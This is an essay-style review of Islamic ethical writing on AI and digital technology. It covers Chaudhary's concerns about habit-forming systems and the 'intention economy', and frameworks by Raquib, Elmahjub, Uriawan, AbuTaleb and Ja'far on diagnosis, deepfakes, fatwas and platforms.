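The science of character aims to improve people's dispositions as well as study them. Chaudhary writes that Islamic teachings strengthen the virtues by helping a person master the self. Tumin and Faizuddin quote the scholar Wael Hallaq, who describes this as work that people do on their own bodies and souls through "deliberate self-conscious choices". A man with a quick temper can't simply decide to be patient. Holding his tongue takes great effort at first, and less after years of practice. Al-Ghazali, whose ethics is the subject of a book on Chaudhary's reference list, held that a trait is part of someone's character once the corresponding acts come easily and without deliberation.

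Chaudhary thinks that digital systems also shape people, but for someone else's benefit. In his view, they induce actions, create habits and reframe choices so that the individual becomes "servant to narrow ideological interests". He borrows an idea from a critique of smart cities, that those in control now work by "inducing action rather than restricting it". He told AI and Faith that he opposes corporations forcing themselves into every interaction as third parties, but is not against digital technology or AI.

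In his workshop talk, Chaudhary gives the example of a warehouse that constantly measures each worker's output. This kind of control can discourage prayer without any manager forbidding it. A worker who stops to pray for ten minutes at midday sees his figures fall below those of his colleagues, and after a few weeks he may begin to put off praying until he gets home. Chaudhary adds that a workplace where Muslims struggle to find time for prayer is probably bad for everyone else too, and mentions Amazon warehouse workers who hesitated to take toilet breaks.

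The difference must lie in whether people would approve of the habit on reflection, and in whose purposes it serves. It is not a contrast between choice and habit, because al-Ghazali's patient man has a habit, and so does anyone who has prayed five times a day for thirty years. An app that reminds a woman of prayer times also induces an action, but it is one she already wants to perform.

Even a habit she approves of can fall short of *ihsan*. An app for reading the Qur'an might count how many days in a row she has read, and she might hurry through a page just before midnight only to preserve the count. But without the count she might have stopped reading altogether, and al-Ghazali's method also begins with acts that do not yet come from the right disposition. The app's value to her depends on whether she eventually reads with attention and no longer needs the count.

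These examples cannot establish how often or how badly digital systems damage character. The prayer apps do show that the question is real for many Muslims. But Öhman and colleagues counted posts and did not find out whether subscribers later prayed less, or with less attention. To learn that, researchers would have to follow subscribers over time and compare them with similar people who had not subscribed. They would still have to rely on what people report about their own sincerity.

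Chaudhary wants companies as well as individuals to cultivate virtue. It is harder to see how a company could do this, since the science of character deals with the states of a person's heart. But a company can influence the character of its employees. If it promotes the engineer who made an app hard to put down and ignores the colleague who objected, other employees will learn which behavior it rewards.

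### The "intention economy"

Chaudhary returned to the steering of human choices in *Beware the Intention Economy*, which he and the historian of technology Jonnie Penn published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in December 2024. Advertisers already pay for people's attention in the "attention economy". Chaudhary and Penn warn of a further market in signals of what people intend to do, which chatbots would gather from conversation. In one of their examples, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Will AI Bring an Intention Economy* (2025), a chatbot reminds a user that she mentioned feeling overworked and offers to book a ticket for a film they had talked about. Advertisers would have bid for that moment, and the chatbot would adapt its wording to her vocabulary, her politics and her liking for flattery.

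Penn and Chaudhary argue that such systems would influence both what people want and, in a phrase from Williams (2018), "what they want to want". In an earlier article for *Zygon*, a religion and science journal, Chaudhary quoted the same book on technology designed to keep people viewing as long as possible.

Chaudhary and Penn admit that the intention economy was still "more aspiration than reality" when they wrote. The University of Cambridge's summary of their paper lists early signs of it, including OpenAI's 2023 request for data that "expresses human intention" and the tools Apple gave developers in 2024 for predicting what someone might do next. Both have innocent uses, since an assistant has to recognise intentions to be much help, and Penn says that such developments are not necessarily bad. The blogger Conversable Economist is only partly persuaded that the idea is new, and notes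 that Vance Packard described the manipulation of desires in *The Hidden Persuaders* in 1957.

Neither the paper's abstract nor Cambridge's summary contains an Islamic premise. Penn's stated concerns are for free elections, a free press and fair competition. Three months earlier, Chaudhary gave a similar warning in his essay on Islam and AI, writing that hidden actors can use AI to "breach the sanctity of our minds" and to twist people's will toward the highest bidder. He evidently thinks the warning does not need theology, and a secular reader can accept it for the reasons Penn gives.

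The writer Doc Searls used "intention economy" in 2012 for almost the opposite arrangement, in which customers announce what they want and sellers respond. ProjectVRM's *The Original and the Eventual Intention Economy* (2026) connects this older idea with AI agents that represent the customer. An agent that already has information about what its user wants does not need to capture the user's attention or create new desires.

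Such an agent would answer much of Penn and Chaudhary's objection, because it would carry out the user's intentions without selling them, but it would do little for his character. A man trying to eat less gets no help from an agent that orders dinner as soon as he feels hungry. He might lose weight if he told it to refuse him after eight o'clock, but the agent would then be exercising restraint for him, and he can acquire self-mastery only by practising it.

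## How later writers on Islam and AI have used the article

Chaudhary left the framework for others to build, and several authors have since proposed one. In 2022, Amana Raquib and three co-authors published an ethics of AI based on virtue and the objectives of Islamic law. *Preventing AI Deepfake Abuse* (Uriawan, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) applies the objectives to faked video and audio. *Digital Fiqh and Maqāṣid al-Sharīʿah in the Onlife Condition* (Ja’far, Yaqin and colleagues, 2026) discusses the power of platforms over religious knowledge. *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence* (AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues, 2026) sets out a method for judging AI systems. The Yaqeen Institute, an Islamic research organisation in the United States, published it in June.

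None of these five works lists the 2020 article among its references. Tumin and Faizuddin's article closely resembles the 2020 article's abstract in plan and wording, but the only work of Chaudhary's they cite is his 2019 reply about prayer apps. The sample is small and does not include Ezieddin Elmahjub's 2023 article on Islamic AI ethics, so other authors may well have cited Chaudhary. The best documented reuse is by Chaudhary himself, who drew on the article when AI and Faith asked him for an overview of Islamic concerns about AI.

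Two of the five works, one by Raquib's group and one by AbuTaleb and colleagues, cite *Decolonial AI*, by Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac. It comes immediately after Chaudhary's article in the same journal volume. His ends on page 657, and *Decolonial AI* begins on page 659. Researchers usually find articles by searching, so this doesn't show that either group had seen Chaudhary's.

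When these authors cite earlier Islamic work on AI, they are more likely to cite Elmahjub than Chaudhary. AbuTaleb's group cites Elmahjub, and Uriawan and colleagues cite both him and Raquib. Ja'far and colleagues don't cite Elmahjub, Raquib or Chaudhary, and they write that few studies have combined research on algorithms, digital philosophy and the objectives. Chaudhary reported a similar gap in 2020, as did Tumin and Faizuddin in 2022. Read on their own, these three articles could give the impression that nobody had tried to fill the gap in the meantime.

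### Tumin and Faizuddin's parallel abstract

The abstract of Tumin and Faizuddin's article follows Chaudhary's closely, with the same four steps in the same order.

| Step | Abstract of 2020 | Abstract of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | "open the way to philosophical engagement" | "pave the path for philosophical discussion" |
| Background | "the wide field of ethical theories in the Islamic tradition" | "the diverse range of ethical theories found within the Islamic tradition" |
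| Examples | themes that "conceal underlying philosophical and theological issues" | themes that "obscure underlying philosophical and theological difficulties" |
| Comparison | "converge or diverge with other strands of scholarship" | "converge or differ from other lines of research" |

Their conclusion also resembles Chaudhary's article. He calls for a framework that accounts for the "nature, exigencies and affordances" of digital technologies, and they call for one that considers the technologies' "nature, requirements, and affordances". They also describe Islam's universal teachings as a "super-cultural system", an expression Chaudhary uses in his later essay.

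Nothing in the two texts explains why the 2020 article is missing from their list. Because of the overlap, a reader who finds the same point in both should not count it as the view of two independent authorities.

Some of their sources appeared after Chaudhary's article, such as a 2021 paper on Morocco, which they describe as one of the first countries to ban facial recognition. They acknowledge that it is unclear how much Islamic principles influenced the ban. They also suggest that Muslims could either reimagine the digital to suit Islamic teachings or express those teachings anew for a world in which the digital is the background to life. Raquib's work is the most developed attempt at the first approach.

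### Raquib's ranking of benefits

Raquib teaches at the Institute of Business Administration in Karachi. In the University of Notre Dame's *Tech on Earth Features Dr. Amana Raquib on 'Islam and Postmodern Technology'*, she doubts that she could help engineers who came to her with a single technology, because each technology is connected to many others. Chaudhary cites her 2015 book on the objectives and technology, so any influence between them ran from her to him.

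Her 2022 framework, written with three colleagues, sorts a technology's benefits into the jurists' three tiers, which it calls essentials, needs and enhancements. A benefit in a higher tier outweighs one in a lower tier, and the good of the community comes before the good of an individual. A benefit's tier can vary between societies, because a luxury in one may be a need in another.

The group's main example is AI that diagnoses disease. They class saving a patient's life as an essential and doing it more efficiently as an enhancement. If the software endangers more lives than a human doctor would, a hospital that adopts it for efficiency gives up an essential for an enhancement, so it should keep the doctor.

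This reasoning depends heavily on the facts. Speed is a convenience for a patient with a harmless cyst, but it helps save the life of a stroke patient, who loses brain tissue every minute. In a district with no radiologist, the alternative to the software may be no diagnosis at all. Accuracy has also changed since 2022. AbuTaleb and colleagues mention a study in which an OpenAI model outperformed physicians at diagnostic reasoning, and a hospital that found the same on its own wards could use Raquib's ranking to justify adopting the software. The ranking is useful because the hospital must state what kind of benefit it expects, but that answer largely decides whether the ranking supports adoption.

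Raquib's group adds the principle of blocking the means, which forbids an act because of the harm it is likely to lead to. They apply it to software that estimates whether a convicted person will offend again. If judges rely on the estimate, a mistake can keep someone in prison for years, so the principle rules the software out. But judges also pass wrong sentences without software, and the principle is a reason to prefer them only if the software makes matters worse. Raquib could reply that a judge has to give reasons, which the defendant can challenge on appeal.

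### Virtue, and the doubt about the objectives

The other half of the framework concerns character. Raquib and her colleagues draw on the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who lists twelve "technomoral virtues", including honesty, self-control and humility, that people need to live well with new technology. They criticize Vallor for avoiding the question of what human beings essentially are so that her list can appeal to everyone. In their framework, the objectives provide the purpose that Vallor's account lacks, and people who have cultivated the virtues put those objectives into practice.

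The two halves sometimes conflict. On driverless cars, the group argues that preventing accidents is only one goal. They say driving can also teach responsibility and empathy, which they call an "equal social good", and that an intemperate person kept from driving may kill in some other way. But their own ranking treats life as an essential, and people can learn patience in other ways, such as looking after children. If driverless cars did prevent many deaths, it would be hard to justify keeping human drivers for the sake of their characters.

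The framework partly answers the doubt about whether the objectives are enough for digital technology. Raquib's group agrees with Chaudhary that modern technology can redefine what people count as a harm or a benefit. They respond by making revelation the fixed standard and by asking why anyone wants a technology before asking how to use it. Unlike Abdallah's method, the framework does not take the technology as given, so the maker of the courier's electric van would have to justify the software lock before selling the van.

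But the ranking doesn't settle who owns the fast charging, because both sides' claims fall under the same objective. Raquib's group also lists what each objective should protect in a technological society, and describes the list as Raquib's own proposal, not an agreed one.

They report wider agreement on general points. In December 2021, two of the authors helped organise a conference in Lahore on Islamic ethics and AI, where participants endorsed twelve statements. One is that principles cannot make the use of AI ethical without moral, educational, economic and legal systems to support them. This resembles Chaudhary's criticism of corporate principles. The participants also named six interests to protect, adding dignity to the classical five, whereas Chaudhary replaces lineage with dignity.

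Facebook gave Raquib's project a grant and also supported the conference. The organisers say the company did not influence the agenda. But a company can improve its reputation by funding ethics without changing its products, and Chaudhary's phrase "ethics theatre" would fit that.

### Honour and deepfakes

Uriawan and colleagues also use six objectives, but their sixth is honour. They consider it essential because a deepfake can destroy a woman's reputation without harming her body or property. Based on a review of ten sources, they recommend that legislators recognise psychological and reputational harm, that developers of high-risk models accept ethical audits and add watermarks, and that schools teach *tabayyun*, the Qur'anic duty to verify a report before acting on it.

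In their view, Western AI ethics mostly reacts after harm is done, while Islamic ethics works on people's intentions beforehand. Working on intentions could plausibly help with the many people who forward a shocking clip without thinking, but it is less likely to stop a blackmailer, who already knows he is doing wrong. His victim also needs laws and detection tools.

They acknowledge that their framework is untested, that multinational companies have little reason to accept audits based on Islamic law, and that a government could use a law protecting honour to censor its critics. *Deepfake-induced harm and AI accountability* also finds that three recent Islamic works on digital harm treat honour as an ethical principle but do not base a specific proposal for civil liability on it.

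### Elmahjub's plural standards

The frameworks discussed so far assume that Muslims can agree on what counts as good. Elmahjub (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics*, makes disagreement part of his theory. He assesses AI by *maslaha*, or human good, which he defines as an ethical state of affairs in harmony with God's will. Under one interpretation, this good is welfare, and a society may build whatever AI infrastructure produces the most of it. Under the other, people have duties, so what is right cannot be judged only by calculating benefits. Elmahjub finds support for both interpretations in Islamic jurisprudence and therefore argues for more than one standard.

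On Elmahjub's account, a jurist who emphasises welfare and one who emphasises duty can disagree while both arguing within the Islamic tradition. For example, a health ministry might want to train a cancer-detection model on every patient's records without asking the patients. The first jurist could point to the lives the model would save, while the second could object that the patients spoke to their doctors in confidence.

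Elmahjub's approach is more realistic than Chaudhary's claim that revelation and the four schools give guidance in every circumstance. It also suits Elmahjub's purpose of bringing Islamic thought into a debate he considers too Western, because Muslims can take part without first agreeing on a single position.

The ministry still has to decide, and it can choose whichever interpretation supports what it already wanted to do. Floridi's term "ethics shopping" fits this. One safeguard would be to make the ministry state its interpretation in advance and keep to it. If welfare overrides confidentiality for cancer records, the same should apply when researchers ask for the records of ministers and their families.

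Raquib's six-page *Commentary on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics* (2023) discussed Elmahjub's article in the same journal. The framework she and her colleagues published the year before contains reasons to resist the welfare interpretation. They argued that a calculation of utility carries the bias of whoever makes it, and that a powerful technology can do irreversible damage before anyone knows enough to include that damage in the calculation. A supporter of the ministry could answer that refusing to build the model also has irreversible effects, since some cancers will go undetected.

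In *Plural media ethics*, the anthropologist Kramer (2021) criticises scholars who look for a common foundation for media ethics and then measure Islam against it. He also wishes some writers on Islamic media ethics had made clear that they were describing modern reformist movements and not Islam as such. Kramer would rather study ethical teachings through the institutions that produce them. His example is an Urdu book on young Muslims and social media by the president of Jamaat-e-Islami Hind, an Indian reformist organisation.

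His advice applies to the frameworks discussed here, which come from a business school in Karachi, a research institute in the United States and state universities in Indonesia. Something that looks like an enhancement in one place may be a need in another. Elmahjub's two interpretations partly allow for this difference, but both are ways of reasoning about law, while Kramer is equally interested in how believers form their character through everyday practice.

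### From objectives to rulings

AbuTaleb and colleagues do much of the practical work that Chaudhary left undone, although they do not draw on him. They start from a general objective, such as protecting the intellect, and derive a narrower one for digital technology, such as having AI support people's moral reasoning rather than replace it. From this they derive design rules, under which a system should disclose its limitations and refer personal religious questions to a qualified scholar.

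They recommend the jurisprudence of balancing (*fiqh al-muwazanat*) where no text clearly forbids a technology. This method is used to choose between competing benefits, between competing harms, or between a benefit and a harm that occur together. Anyone who uses it must know the objectives and maxims, check which legal category the technology belongs to, understand how it works in practice, consider its long-term consequences, and decide what deserves priority. They describe this list of five conditions as modern, though the conditions have classical roots.

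Their test case is whether AI may issue fatwas. The arguments they mention in favour are the shortage of scholars and a program's ability to adapt its answer to a person's school of law and level of knowledge. Those against are errors, bias and the loss of contact with living teachers. Tests in 2024 found that legal research tools gave false information in 17 to 34 per cent of answers. The authors accept that newer models rarely invent citations, but say these models still apply real precedents to the wrong situations. They conclude that AI may help scholars with research and teach settled rules, but must not issue fatwas on its own.

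The weighing has the same weakness as Raquib's example of diagnosis. The authors classify easier access to religious guidance as an enhancement, but also say that for many Muslims in places with few scholars, the alternative to AI is "a complete absence of guidance". For a recent convert who knows no scholar and must arrange his father's funeral by tomorrow, access looks more like a need.

Their better argument is that a scholar is accountable to the community as well as to God, and can explain how he reached a ruling. This helps explain why they distinguish transmitting a known rule from judging a particular case. Dubai's fatwa service covered about two hundred questions on ritual prayer in its pilot phase, and much of that work was probably transmitting known rules. But a user who asks whether her illness excuses her from standing in prayer needs someone to judge her case.

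Chaudhary left it unclear what a well-meaning engineer is responsible for when her work causes harm. AbuTaleb and colleagues draw on the classical law of liability (*daman*), under which a person can be liable for damage without having sinned. An engineer who meant well may therefore owe compensation even if God does not blame her. The AI system cannot be liable because it is a tool, so responsibility falls on whoever designed, deployed or used it.

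Dividing that responsibility is harder. Classical law usually holds the person who directly caused the harm liable before anyone who contributed indirectly. If a nurse follows a chatbot's advice and gives the wrong dose, this rule would hold her liable before the company, even if the company knew about the fault. The authors clearly want companies to answer for foreseeable harm, which would require some adjustment to the rule.

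They also borrow from the scholars who tested reports about the Prophet, and want Muslims to treat AI output with similar suspicion. Those scholars faced many forgeries, so they placed the burden of proof on the person who passed a report on and investigated each transmitter's reliability. Similarly, an imam who quotes a chatbot in a sermon should be able to say where the statement came from, and naming the chatbot would not be enough.

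### Judging the platforms

Ja'far and colleagues are closer to Chaudhary in subject. They begin with the onlife, the concept he ended his article with, but they take it directly from Floridi. They argue for a "digital fiqh" in which jurists would evaluate the systems that determine what Muslims see, as well as ruling on whether particular products are permissible.

They match four objectives to problems on platforms: religion to which religious content people see, intellect to misinformation and echo chambers, dignity to online harassment, and property to the exploitation of personal data. Leaving out the protection of life is a serious omission, because platforms can spread incitement to violence or material that encourages self-harm.

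Ja'far and colleagues give the example of YouTube and TikTok, whose recommendation systems promote content that holds people's attention. A preacher who denounces his rivals for a minute may therefore reach far more viewers than a scholar who spends an hour explaining why jurists disagree. Their argument is plausible, but they do not measure the effect, and they suggest that later researchers compare platforms and study users' behaviour.

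If a platform promoted "authentic" religious knowledge as a remedy, someone would have to decide which scholars were authentic, and a government could use that power to silence preachers it disliked. Sardar hoped information technology would free Muslims from dependence on the *ulema*, but ranking sermons by preachers' credentials would restore some of that dependence.

The two 2026 works suit different situations. A mosque committee considering a chatbot for its website can use AbuTaleb's method, because the committee can accept or reject the chatbot. It cannot choose which sermons YouTube recommends to its members at home. For that problem, Ja'far and colleagues propose teaching digital literacy in Islamic education and building alternative platforms. AbuTaleb and colleagues also call for regional cloud networks and AI models trained on carefully chosen Islamic material. In 1988, Sardar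 already wanted Muslim countries to generate their own information, but training a large model costs much more than maintaining a library.
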